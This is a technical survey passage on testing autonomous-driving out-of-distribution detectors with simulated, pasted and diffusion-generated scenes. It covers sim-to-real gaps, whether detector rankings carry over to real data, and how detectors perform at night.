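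The most obvious artefact of rendering is that the whole image looks artificial, which may raise anomaly scores everywhere if the detector was trained on photographs. Simulators also model some sensors less realistically than others. According to Pani, CARLA's simulated laser scanner is unaffected by the weather, so it produces the same scan in a downpour as on a dry day.

Strange objects in CARLA also cause traffic jams that may keep the test car from reaching them. Bogdoll and colleagues turn the traffic lights on its route green and send other vehicles around the blocked lane. They label the diverted vehicles separately so that evaluators can exclude them, because these vehicles drive differently from those in the training data. Pani removed all other vehicles from the test runs because they kept hitting the objects first, which leaves the objects on unusually empty roads.

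### Pasting an object into a photograph

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) includes a test set called Fishyscapes Static, which keeps the real street and adds only the object. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, its makers cut out objects of 12 Pascal VOC classes, among them sofas, cows, boats and aeroplanes, and blended them into labelled Cityscapes images. In its simplest form, pasting computes each pixel $x$ of the new image as

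$$I'(x) = m(x)\,O(x) + (1 - m(x))\,I(x)$$

where $I$ is the street photograph, $O$ is the picture of the object, and the mask $m$ is 1 on the object, 0 elsewhere and something in between along a softened edge. The mask also supplies the label for the unknown object. Every other pixel keeps the label that the Cityscapes annotators gave it.

Pasting objects into photographs takes little effort, and researchers can choose the object, its size and its position. A companion set, Fishyscapes Web, uses objects found online, and Pani writes that its makers intended to add new objects every couple of months. But the scene keeps the light and weather of the original photograph, so pasting can't turn a daytime Cityscapes street into a night scene.

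Simple pasting also leaves the photograph unchanged wherever $m$ is 0, so the sofa casts no shadow and has no reflection on a wet road. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the direction of the light in a Fishyscapes image and found that it differed between the object and the street. They also criticise unnatural orientations and visible edges, and point out that techniques for detecting manipulated photographs work well on images like these. An out-of-distribution detector could therefore get a good score by responding to the edit.

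This worry is greater for detectors that were also trained on pasted objects, as one version of RbA was. Pani's results suggest that detectors learn more from such training than how to spot seams. On Pani's rendered objects, which have no seams, Mask2Anomaly's AP was 10.0% without fine-tuning and 64.0% after fine-tuning on simulator images with pasted COCO objects. Its FPR95 was still very poor after fine-tuning, at 95.0%.

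A simple control would be to paste known objects as well, such as a car from a different photograph. If the detector flags the pasted car but not the cars already in the scene, it is probably reacting to the pasting.

### Inserting a shape into a laser scan

A laser scanner sends out beams in fixed directions and records how far each one travels and how strongly the surface reflects it. An inserted object has to fit this pattern, and a dense cloud of points copied from a 3-D model would not. For example, the simulated scanner in SDAC has 64 beams spread over 28.8 degrees vertically. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 24 cm apart at 30 metres, so an 80 cm high sofa would appear as only three or four lines of points.

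*Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022) adjusts the reflection strengths of an object's points to match the target dataset, then adds these points to the scan. The points behind the object remain, although a real object would have blocked the beams that produced them. *LiON* (2023), which makes scenes for training, instead changes the distances of points already in the scan. For example, a point on the road at 30 metres might move along its beam to a sofa at 20 metres, so that beam no longer has a point behind the sofa.

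*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), probably the paper behind the LIDO detector, creates test scenes by inserting shapes from the ModelNet library into three real datasets. One has 6,019 scans from a 32-beam scanner, another has 500 from a 40-beam scanner, and the third has 4,071 from a 64-beam scanner. Each dataset comes in two versions, one with a single unknown object per scan and one with several. The street keeps its existing labels, and every inserted point is labeled "unknown". Researchers can vary the objects, their number and the scanner resolution this way, but not the weather in the original scans.

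The method adjusts the number and spacing of an object's points to match the scanner's beams, and it also adjusts the points' reflection strengths. Those strengths are partly guesswork, since the shape of a chair doesn't determine how well its fabric reflects laser light. If the guesses are off, a detector could pick out the inserted objects by reflection strength alone.

Size can also reveal that an object is artificial. *LiON* warns that an earlier method, which makes unknowns by resizing objects already in the scan, may teach a model to recognise them just by how sparse their points are. *LiON* enlarges its shapes by a random factor between 1 and 7, because they tend to be smaller than the objects in the scan. That may be acceptable for training, but in a test it could produce unrealistically large objects, such as a chair several metres tall.

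### Generating or editing images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. A text prompt guides the result, and so can a second input such as a label map. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, use such models to produce road scenes with unknown objects:

1. They give the model a label map of a street and a prompt that describes the weather, the place and the time of day, and it generates a matching scene.
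2. A second network proposes boxes on the drivable surface, with sizes that depend on how far away the object should appear.
3. A diffusion model fills each box with an object named in a prompt, such as "sofa" or "dog".
4. Grounding-SAM, a segmentation model that takes text prompts, finds the new object and outlines it.

The resulting 10,230 images show 93 kinds of object in six weather and light conditions, including night. The researchers selected 1,200 of them by hand as a test set, favouring those with clear labels.

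No simulator supplies the outline of the generated sofa, so the accuracy of its label depends on how well Grounding-SAM outlines it. Selecting images with clear labels removes some errors but probably also removes objects that are hard to outline, such as a dark mattress in fog. The test images also come from the same pool as the training images, so a detector trained on the full pool would have been trained on the test images.

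Liu, Li and colleagues call StreetHazards a copy-paste dataset with mismatched lighting, but Hendrycks and colleagues inserted 3-D models and rendered the scenes again to avoid that mismatch.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, edit existing photographs instead. For their benchmark, navdream, they use the image generator Flux to restyle 2,304 real driving scenes in ten ways each, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk and motion blur. With three cameras per scene, this makes 69,120 images, each taking about 50 seconds of graphics-processor time. They test software that plans the car's path, not OOD detectors. They use the human driver's original path as the correct answer for all ten versions, which is valid only if the edit leaves the road and everything on it in place.

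Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, found that a diffusion model asked to change the weather or surroundings sometimes altered the road too, by widening it, adding a junction or making a straight road turn left. They compared three methods of editing simulator images, and between 52% and 99% of the results were valid, depending on the method. The best method keeps the road pixels and repaints the rest. This preserves the road's shape but also its original lighting, so a "night" image could show a sunlit road under a dark sky. Repainting the whole image afterwards makes it more coherent but can change the road again.

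Baresi and colleagues check for bad edits by running a segmentation model on the original and edited images and comparing the two road outlines. Human judges agreed on 87 image pairs, rating 64 valid and 23 invalid. The automatic check accepted 3 of the invalid pairs and rejected 16 of the valid ones. Baresi and colleagues report the first error rate as 3% because they divide by all 87 pairs, but the check accepted 13% of the invalid pairs.

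The same check would be weaker for testing OOD detectors. It works because the segmentation model has a class for road. A model with no class for crates or sofas couldn't reliably detect that the edit had turned a crate into a patch of snow or a sofa into something like a parked car. Someone would have to compare the unknown object in every pair of images, or keep its pixels unchanged and accept that it is lit differently from the street.

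A test with unrealistic images may also look more demanding than it is. In experiments by Baresi and colleagues, the editing method that exposed the most driving failures also produced the images that people rated least realistic, so the lack of realism may have caused some of those failures.

Nguyen and colleagues rejected the video generators Sora and Veo 3 for their staged events because complex scenes broke the laws of physics unpredictably. The generators' content rules also prohibited child characters. The researchers tried another model to make their CARLA clips look more like real video, but it spoiled the physical contact between people and objects.

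### The same street at noon and at midnight

The main advantage of simulation is that it can vary one factor at a time. In a random mix of scenes, a detector may score worse at night only because the night images contain harder objects. For example, Mask2Anomaly's AP on Pani's images was 84.6% at sunset, 58.3% at noon and 61.7% at night, and Pani could not explain the differences. The test had only 25 runs, each with a randomly chosen town and weather, so each light condition averaged about eight runs, with different streets and probably different objects. Pani suggests building datasets that focus on one condition at a time.

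A paired design avoids this. Suppose a researcher places a sofa 40 metres ahead of the car on a CARLA street, fixes the position of the camera and of every pedestrian and vehicle, and renders the scene at noon. The researcher then changes the time to midnight, switches on the headlights and street lamps, and renders it again. The sofa covers the same pixels in both images, so one label mask serves for both. Repeating this with 200 combinations of street, object and distance might give these invented results at one fixed threshold:

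| | Found at midnight | Missed at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Found at noon | 120 | 50 |
| Missed at noon | 10 | 20 |

The detection rate is 85% at noon and 65% at midnight. The objects and streets are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference of 20 percentage points. The researcher can also check whether the 50 objects that the detector found only at noon are dark, small or beyond the reach of the headlights. The 10 found only at midnight may be pale objects that stand out against a dark road.

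Wang and colleagues describe the idea behind navdream in terms of probability. If $A$ is the appearance of a scene and $G$ its geometry, then

$$P(A, G) = P(A \mid G)\,P(G)$$

and their test changes $A$ while keeping $G$ fixed. Their ten styles include dawn and dusk but not plain night. SENSE-VAD uses pairs in a different way, keeping the scene fixed and changing the event. A clip of a child running away, for instance, would have a twin in which the child walks calmly beside the guardian. The dataset has only 13 normal clips of this kind for 65 anomalous ones, so most anomalous clips have no twin of their own.

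Pairing also cancels some of the simulator's faults. If the sofa's fabric looks artificial in both the noon and midnight images, it may affect both detection rates about equally. Errors in rendering darkness, headlights or camera noise don't cancel, because they affect only one image of each pair.

A simulator labels the sofa even if it is so far beyond the headlights that its pixels are black. Such objects belong in the test because the car could still hit them, but they need a separate count because no camera-based detector could find them. The midnight scene has the same traffic as the noon scene, whereas a real street would probably be emptier at midnight. Comparing the two scenes therefore measures the effect of light, which is only one of the things that affect a detector's performance on real night drives.

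### Which objects appear, and where

All four methods depend on a chosen list of objects, and even a long list can leave out things a car will meet. StreetHazards includes whales, pirate ships and a lunar module. AnoVox has 178 objects. Of these, 67 are in a "special" category that includes Pokémon characters, some of which could appear on a real street as costumes or cuddly toys. Pani considers the supply of good 3-D models the main problem with simulation. The thesis has one model per type of object, so every ladder in the test uses the same model.

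Researchers often place objects at random or wherever is convenient. Gong and colleagues put small obstacles at random on the road ahead, and Bogdoll and colleagues distribute most of theirs around the centres of lanes. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes and locations of their objects may be unrealistic.

An odd size or position can make an object easier to detect for reasons unrelated to its class. A detector should flag a whale in the street, but one that does may still miss a mattress lying flat. As with objects staged on empty roads, a detector could also do well by flagging anything in the lane. Test makers could check for this by placing known objects, such as pedestrians and bicycles, at the same spots and counting how many the detector flags.

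## How do simulated images differ from real ones, and do scores carry over?

A rendered sofa can be the right kind of object in a plausible place and still give a misleading score, because the street around it is artificial too. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data, and the resulting change in performance. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), treats the gap as a problem for models that learn from synthetic images and then have to work on real ones. Researchers often test OOD detectors in the opposite direction, training them on photographs such as those in Cityscapes and scoring them on simulated scenes. Much of the published evidence is about training on synthetic images, so it bears only indirectly on whether a simulated test is accurate.

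### From the sensor to the street

A renderer produces a clean image unless someone adds the noise and processing of a real camera, as Franchi and colleagues did for the sensor in MUAD. A real camera counts photons, and the count varies by chance even when the scene doesn't change. A patch that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, while a dark patch that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Dark areas of real photographs are therefore grainy, and the camera's software smooths the grain and compresses the image.

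Real lenses also bend straight lines near the edge of the image, spread bright light into flare and collect dirt. The camera keeps adjusting its exposure, so a car leaving a tunnel may record a few frames in which the road is almost white. A simulator can imitate all of this, but someone has to match its settings to a particular camera.

Simulated images can differ greatly from real ones in brightness. Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, compared real driving photographs with images from CARLA and the video game GTA-V. The most common brightness in their CARLA images was lower than in real night photographs, and contrast varied more than in the real sets. Despite this, they infer from a later experiment that CARLA images are brighter than Cityscapes images. Brightness and contrast clearly differ between CARLA and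 real images, but the direction of the difference is less certain.

Simulators take surfaces from a library of textures, and a simulated road may repeat the same few square metres of asphalt. Real asphalt has repairs, oil stains and worn paint. Odd road surfaces cause many false alarms, as they did for embedding density on RoadObstacle21. A detector could therefore have fewer false alarms on a clean simulated road than on a real one, or more if the rendered asphalt differs too much from the detector's training images.

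Light transport is how light travels from the sky and lamps, via the surfaces in the scene, to the camera. On a real street, a red car tints the wet road beside it and a sofa darkens the ground under it. Game engines approximate these effects to save time. If the shadow under a rendered sofa is too weak, the sofa seems to float, which may make it easier to detect than a real one.

Street layouts also differ. The CARLA images of Hernández-Cámara and colleagues come from only two simulated cities. Copying a real route is one way to remove this difference. Virtual KITTI 2, the simulated dataset used in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), repeats the camera's path from real KITTI recordings frame by frame.

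Objects on simulated streets also vary less than those on real ones. If a town has hundreds of parked cars but only a few car models, a detector has fewer chances to raise a false alarm on an unusual-looking car. The unknown objects also lack variety, as with Pani's single ladder model.

### Reflectivity and missing points in laser scans

For a surface that fills the laser beam, the strength $P$ of the returning light is roughly

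$$P \propto \frac{\rho \cos\theta}{R^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, $\theta$ is the angle at which the beam strikes it, measured from the perpendicular, and $R$ is the distance. Suppose white paint reflects 80% of the light and a black tyre 5%. The tyre at 10 metres then returns as much light as the paint at 40 metres. A simulator that treated every surface as white paint would make the tyre's return 16 times too strong, and a detector that uses the strength of the returns would get the wrong evidence.

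A real lidar sensor doesn't register returns that are too weak, so a black object can leave a hole in the scan. A window that lets the beam through or a wet road that reflects it away can do the same. If the simulator records a point for every beam that hits something, an unknown object has a more complete outline than in reality and is probably easier to detect.

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) covers the detection of known objects by roadside laser scanners, using training data from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real site. Corrections to the point density, coordinates, static structures and box-drawing convention all improved detection in real test data, typically by a quarter to three quarters as much as on the validation data. The box convention is a labelling choice unrelated to physics, so some of the apparent sim-to-real gap can come from the labels.

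### How far apart are the images?

Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, measured the difference with 12 properties of each image, among them brightness, contrast, saturation, sharpness, signal-to-noise ratio and the share of overexposed pixels. They trained a normalising flow on the BDD100K training images. This is an invertible network $\eta$ that maps the 12 values to points that follow a standard normal distribution. The log-likelihood of an image with values $x$ is

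$$\ell(x) = \log\left|\det \nabla_x \eta(x)\right| - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \eta(x) \rVert^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

with $d = 12$. The squared term lowers the likelihood of images that land far from the centre, and the determinant corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space. A high value means that the image has the same kind of quality as the training images, whatever it shows.

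Kees and colleagues then drew 100 random images each from the BDD100K test set, the Zenseact Open Dataset of European driving scenes and a public collection of CARLA images. The BDD100K images clustered at high likelihoods. The Zenseact images were more spread out, with many similar to BDD100K and some very different. The CARLA images barely overlapped with BDD100K.

A hundred images per dataset are enough to show such a large separation, but the CARLA images all come from one collection, and other CARLA versions or camera settings might produce images closer to BDD100K. The study doesn't give results for each property, so we can't tell whether noise, colour or exposure sets the CARLA images apart. The Zenseact result shows that moving to another continent and camera also changes image quality, though less.

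A detector may not respond to these properties. When Kees and colleagues replaced the 12 values with features from ResNet-18, an image-classification network, the flow could no longer reliably detect artificial noise, blur, darkness or three other faults. A detector that uses similar features might be less sensitive to rendering than the CARLA result suggests.

The 2024 experiments by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured the effect on segmentation. They trained small networks on either Cityscapes or CARLA, ten times each, and tested them on both and on two other datasets. These are the mean IoU scores of their standard network, on a scale from 0 to 1:

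| Test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (real, day) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nighttime Driving (real, night) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| CARLA | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| GTA-V | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The fall from 0.75 to 0.51 reflects weather and darkness as well as rendering, because the CARLA images include rain, fog and night. Medium artificial fog alone lowered the Cityscapes-trained network's score on Cityscapes to 0.54. That network did much worse on the real night images than on CARLA. The CARLA-trained network did better on those night images, probably because its training data included night scenes.

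These scores measure how well a network recognises known classes, so they don't show whether a detector would still give a sofa a higher anomaly score than the road. However, a network that recognises a simulated road poorly may well give it a high anomaly score, which is the main danger in testing with simulated scenes.

### When the detector flags the rendering

Suppose researchers train two detectors on real photographs and set each threshold so that 5% of real, empty roads cause an alarm. They then run both on simulated streets, with and without a sofa in the lane. The table gives invented shares of images with an alarm in the lane:

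| Scene | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Real road, empty | 5% | 5% |
| Simulated road, empty | 85% | 8% |
| Simulated road with a sofa | 90% | 75% |

Detector C is mostly detecting that the images come from CARLA. It raises an alarm in 85% of the simulated empty-road scenes, which are the control and contain nothing unusual. Adding the sofa raises its alarm rate by just 5 percentage points, compared with 67 for detector D. C looks better in the last row alone because that row leaves out the control.

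The two simulated scenes should differ only in whether the sofa is present, so that researchers can also compare the anomaly scores at the pixels it would cover. The normal twins in SENSE-VAD serve a similar purpose.

A detector that responds to rendering instead of unfamiliar objects is most misleading when the known examples are photographs and the unknown ones are rendered. If it gives every rendered pixel a higher score than any photographed one, its AUROC is 100%, even if it can't tell a rendered sofa from a rendered road. If the known and unknown pixels come from the same simulated images, and rendering raises all their scores by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change and neither do AUROC and AP. But a threshold chosen on real images would then cause far too many false alarms, so a good AUROC in simulation doesn't show that the threshold works there.

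Testing a detector on an empty simulated street can't expose every shortcut it might use. Imported objects may have sharper textures or weaker shadows than the street around them, so the detector may flag a sofa because of how it was rendered rather than because it is unfamiliar. Importing known objects, such as cars, from the same source would reveal this, just as pasting cars into photographs would for edited images.

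Training and testing in the same simulator creates the reverse problem, a false positive rate that is too low. The rendered look no longer causes false alarms because the detector was trained on it. The detector also learns the simulator's small stock of textures and car models, so if the test streets reuse them, it recognises ordinary objects more easily than it would on a new real road. The CARLA-trained network in the 2024 table scored 0.90 in its own simulator and 0.50 on Cityscapes, so its simulator score was a very poor predictor of its performance on real streets.

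Reserving some towns for testing, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for StreetHazards, prevents a detector from memorising the streets it is tested on. This may not be enough if the towns share the same trees, cars and road surfaces. A stricter test would also keep some of these out of training.

### Equal scores, equal rankings and equal failures

Simulation results can carry over to real images in one sense but not others. A detector may get the same score on both kinds of images, the same detectors may score best on both, or a detector may fail on the same things for the same reasons.

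Equal scores on simulated and real images matter when simulation is used to estimate how often a detector will miss a real sofa. But a detector could find 70% of objects in both by coincidence, for example if the simulated objects are larger and so easier to detect, while the rendering makes them harder to recognise. Changing either the object size or the rendering would then make the scores differ.

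To choose between detectors, it is enough for the ranking to carry over, even if all the scores change. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. For $n$ methods without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five methods:

| Method | AP, simulated | AP, real | Rank, simulated | Rank, real | $d^2$ |
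|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62% | 44% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 55% | 46% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 48% | 30% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| S | 40% | 12% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| T | 31% | 21% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. The scores fall by 9 to 28 points, but the ranking stays mostly the same. Someone who chose method P for its score on simulated images would get an AP on real images only 2 points below that of the best method.

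Five methods are too few to prove much, though. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 8 of these give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated rankings would correlate that strongly about 7% of the time. With ten or twenty methods, a correlation of 0.8 would be strong evidence that the rankings are related.

The hardest similarity to establish is that a detector misses the same objects in real and simulated images. Suppose researchers rebuild 100 real scenes, with one object each, in a simulator, and the detector misses 30 objects in each version. If the misses were independent, about 9 objects would be missed in both versions, and the simulated misses wouldn't help predict which real objects the detector will miss, even though the two detection rates are identical. If the overlap were near 30, the simulator would be useful for finding the detector's weak points.

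Even when a model gives the same output for a real image and a synthetic one, that output can depend on different parts of the image. Safaei and colleagues tested this with three fixed models, one that predicts a steering angle, one that outlines the drivable area and one that finds lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The places that had to change form a map of the evidence the output depends on. They compared the maps for real KITTI images with those for synthetic counterparts from ten image generators.

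Neither similar outputs nor similar appearance reliably predicted similar maps. For all three models, the rank correlations were weak at most and inconsistent. As a check, Safaei and colleagues built a case where they knew the model's evidence differed although its outputs agreed, and their method found the difference. The maps are approximations, and none of the three models detects unknown objects, but the weak correlations are still a reason not to assume that a detector flags a simulated sofa on the same evidence as a real one.

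### Evidence from training on simulated images

The most favourable results for simulation come from lane detection. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, made LanEvil++, a set of CARLA scenes with misleading shadows, reflections and tyre marks. They trained the same lane detector on simulated images without these illusions or on real images, then tested it on three real datasets. These are its F1 scores, in percent:

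| Real test set | Trained on real images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated, then 100 real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 | 91.56 | 94.23 |
| CULane | 76.68 | 69.32 | 73.98 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 89.15 | 92.58 |

Training in simulation lowered scores by 4.6 to 7.4 points, and using a hundred real images recovered about half of that loss or more. Lane markings are simple shapes, so this is probably close to the best case.

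Transfer from real to simulated images matters more for a benchmark. Models trained on real images scored only between 48% and 58% on the simulated test, partly because its scenes are hard and include the illusions. Even a smaller version of the same detector, trained in the simulator, scored only 54% on test scenes without illusions and 43% on those with them. Fine-tuning the real-trained models on simulated images raised their scores by 9 to 15 points, which is probably a better indication of how much the unfamiliar simulator had lowered them.

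Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate how natural the images looked. The simulated ones averaged 3.89 out of 5 and the real ones 3.98. For edited driving photographs, *CoLT-Drive* (2026) reports ratings modestly below those of real images and doesn't claim that the two look equivalent to people. Such ratings can reveal visible flaws such as a floating sofa, but a network may respond to noise or colour statistics that people ignore.

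Another training experiment involved unknown objects. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual training outliers of four detectors with generated scenes from ClimaOoD and tested the detectors on four real datasets. AP improved in 14 of the 16 detector-dataset combinations, and the average gain across all 16 was about 3 points. For the two detectors they examined more closely, the old and new training sets were the same size, so their gains did not come from extra images.

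This shows that the generated scenes are useful for training, but not that a score on them predicts a score on real scenes. The success of training with pasted COCO objects suggests that a detector can learn from crude images, but those images would make a poor test.

Synthetic training images don't always help. *BodyBridge* (2026) converts simulated pedestrians and other vulnerable road users into more realistic images. In its detection experiment, detectors were trained on real images plus generated images from one of five variants of the method, then tested on real KITTI images. Averaged over six training runs, all five variants did worse than training on the real images alone, though the *BodyBridge* version had the smallest drop in performance.

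### Do rankings carry over?

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, came closest to testing whether scores carry over, though they used a diffusion model instead of a simulator. They generated images from the label maps of the Cityscapes validation set, with prompts for night, rain, snow, fog and India. They then tested 40 segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and compared each model's mean IoU on the generated images with its mean IoU on real images of the same condition.

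The correlations between models' scores on generated images and their scores on real ones were 0.85 for night, 0.86 for rain, 0.85 for snow, 0.77 for fog and 0.71 for India. The night correlation was more than twice that between the models' ordinary Cityscapes scores and their real night scores. A larger image generator raised the correlations for fog and India to 0.89 and 0.93 but made little difference for night and snow. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result.

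Loiseau and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line. With 40 models of very different quality, the correlation can be high because weak models do badly everywhere, even if the order of the best few is unreliable. Someone choosing among the five best models would need to know the correlation within that group.

They also used a diffusion model to add unknown objects to Cityscapes photographs, and tested how well the same 40 models recognised these objects. They report that the scores correlate strongly with results on *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. This is the most direct evidence that an artificial test can rank models by their response to unknown objects. But most of the street in each edited photograph was still real, and the test used ordinary segmentation models, not the specialised detectors that lead today's rankings.

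Simpler image effects are less dependable substitutes for real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared segmentation results on artificially degraded images with results in real bad conditions. Average performance was strongly correlated. Artificial snow agreed closely with real snow, but artificial fog and brightness changes correlated only weakly with their real counterparts. In Loiseau and colleagues' experiments, a physics-based fog simulator reached a correlation of 0.82, so the quality of the effect probably matters as much as the type of weather.

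For specialised detectors, Liu and colleagues published enough results to compare the ranking on ClimaOoD with those on real datasets. These are the AP scores in percent, before any training on ClimaOoD:

| Method | ClimaOoD | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 80.5 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| RPL | 77.3 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 |
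| Mask2Anomaly | 59.0 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| RbA | 51.0 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |

RbA ranks last on the generated images and first on three of the four real datasets. Spearman's correlation between scores on ClimaOoD and scores on each real dataset, in the order of the table, is −0.2, −0.4, 0 and −0.8. The detector with the best ClimaOoD score is the worst of the four on RoadObstacle21.

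The methods' rankings also differ among the real datasets. The six pairwise correlations between these rankings range from −0.6 to 0.8 and average 0.1. With only four methods, unrelated rankings would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 17% of the time. Individual scores also vary between papers. For example, UNO's AP on RoadObstacle21 is 13 points higher in the comparison by Delić and colleagues. The ClimaOoD results don't support the idea that rankings carry over, but there are too few of them to refute it.

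SENSE-VAD includes real clips to test transfer from simulation, but its results don't show whether scores carry over. It has only six real clips, four with abnormal events and two without. Nguyen and colleagues combined them with the simulated clips and reported one AUROC per method, so readers can't compare the simulated and real results. Even with separate results, the ranking of methods would mean little, because the best method reached only 57%, little better than chance.

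No published study seems to have tested directly whether a ranking of OOD detectors on fully rendered scenes carries over to real ones. Such a study would have to test at least ten detectors on real scenes with staged objects and on simulated copies of those scenes, like the copies of KITTI scenes in Virtual KITTI 2. It would also need a second set of real scenes, because rankings differ between real datasets too. Judging by the 2021 results of Chan and colleagues, if the simulated and real rankings had a rank correlation of 0.6, the simulator would predict the ranking on a real dataset about as well as another real dataset does.

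## What happens to detectors at night?

At night, a detector may miss a sofa on the road because it barely differs from the unlit asphalt, or it may flag the asphalt because it no longer looks like the road in the training images. Both errors are likely in detectors trained on Cityscapes, whose images were taken in daytime.

### What darkness does to a camera image

With little light available, a camera can amplify its signal or keep the shutter open longer. Amplification brightens the noise along with the scene. A longer exposure collects more light and so reduces the noise, but it blurs anything that moves. If an object crosses the view at speed $v$ and distance $Z$, an exposure of length $t$ smears it over

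$$b = \frac{f\,v\,t}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose a deer runs across the road at 10 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a camera with $f = 2000$. An exposure of 5 milliseconds smears it over 5 pixels, and one of 30 milliseconds over 30. The longer exposure wipes out much of the outline and texture that a network uses to tell a deer from a bush.

On an unlit road, most of the light comes from the car's own headlights, and it weakens with the square of the distance. A sofa at 60 metres receives a quarter of the light it would at 30 metres, so the relative noise in each of its pixels is about twice as high. Dipped headlights also point downwards. They may light a deer's legs and leave its body dark, so that the camera records a few thin vertical shapes instead of an animal. The edge of the beam also creates a sharp line across the road that doesn't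 exist by day.

Glare from oncoming headlights exceeds the sensor's range, and some of the light scatters inside the lens and hides whatever is beside them. Laskar and colleagues list such bursts of light among the difficulties in ISSU's low-light images. Sodium street lamps also make colours harder to distinguish. They give off almost only yellow-orange light, so a red object and a grey one look alike.

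Lit patches and reflections tend to raise the anomaly scores of ordinary road, while an unlit object may score about the same as the dark road around it, so no single threshold would solve both problems.

### Laser scanners in the dark

A laser scanner supplies its own infrared light, so it doesn't need daylight or headlights, and a sofa has nearly the same shape in a scan at night as in daylight. Darkness can even help slightly, because sunlight adds background light that makes weak returns harder to detect.

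A laser-based detector could have a different error rate at night even if darkness has no effect on the sensor, because the street may have fewer pedestrians, more parked cars, and dew or fog. A model that combines a laser scanner with a camera can also be affected by the camera's problems at night.

DriveOSS includes real laser scans from only three night drives: two of its 16 test drives (357 of 3,759 frames) and one training drive (184 frames). Yan and colleagues report their scores for all conditions together, so the results don't show whether any detector does as well at night as by day. The night frames also contain about 120 unknown points each, compared with about 500 in clear weather, which would lower average precision (AP) at night even for an equally good detector.

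### Should night itself raise an alarm?

Whether night is out-of-distribution depends on the training data. Night is a clear appearance shift for a model trained on Cityscapes. It is formally in-distribution for a model trained on the DriveOSS drives, but one drive can't include many kinds of night street.

The argument for raising an alarm at night is that the perception model is less reliable then. In the 2024 cross-test by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, a network trained on Cityscapes scored about two thirds lower on night images than on daytime ones. A detector should flag conditions that cause a drop that large, even if every object on the road belongs to a known class.

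The argument for detectors staying silent on ordinary night frames is that night lies within the operational design domain of many cars, and a constant alarm is useless there. Suppose a car records ten frames per second during an hour of night driving, or 36,000 in total, and a sofa appears in 50 of them. A detector that raises an alarm in every frame finds the sofa every time, but only 0.14% of its alarms are for frames that contain it, and an alarm gives the car no information beyond the fact that it is night.

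In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan and colleagues do not count a change in how a known object looks as an anomaly. They exclude a region from scoring if a strong shift away from Cityscapes makes it ambiguous. This is reasonable for testing object detection, but it also excludes some of the places where darkness makes the image hardest to interpret.

A detector can also produce separate outputs for unfamiliar conditions and unknown objects. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) first estimates how likely the whole image is to come from unfamiliar conditions, then scores each pixel for unknown objects. It uses the first estimate to adjust the model, but a car could also use it to decide when to slow down or refuse a trip.

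Separate outputs for darkness and unfamiliar objects seem better than a single score, because the car needs to respond to them differently. Darkness lasts for hours and affects the whole image, so the car can respond once, by driving more slowly or not at all. A sofa in the road requires braking or steering within seconds. A single score doesn't show which response is needed. If the car is meant to drive at night, its developer can also address darkness more directly by training on night images.

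### Measured results at night

Chan and colleagues published what is still the clearest comparison of specialised detectors by lighting in 2021. The entropy detector with outlier training had an AP of 85.1% on the main obstacle images but only 41.0% at night. Road inpainting was far behind on the main images, at 52.6%, but ahead at night, at 51.2%. One likely reason is that it repaints each patch of road from the road around it. Darkness affects the patch and its surroundings alike, so comparing them still works.

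Darkness alone may not explain why the entropy detector's AP halves at night, because its AP was almost as low (43.2%) on wet roads in sunlight. The detector may do poorly on any road surface that looks unlike Cityscapes, whether dark or shining. The scenes also differ in their objects and locations, and the main set has only eight scenes, so one difficult road can account for much of a difference in AP.

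Chan and colleagues left their extra track of night and extreme-weather images out of the main results because those images differed so much from the training data. This kept the main comparison focused on unknown objects, but it also meant that a detector could rank first even if it failed at night, and readers of those results would not have noticed.

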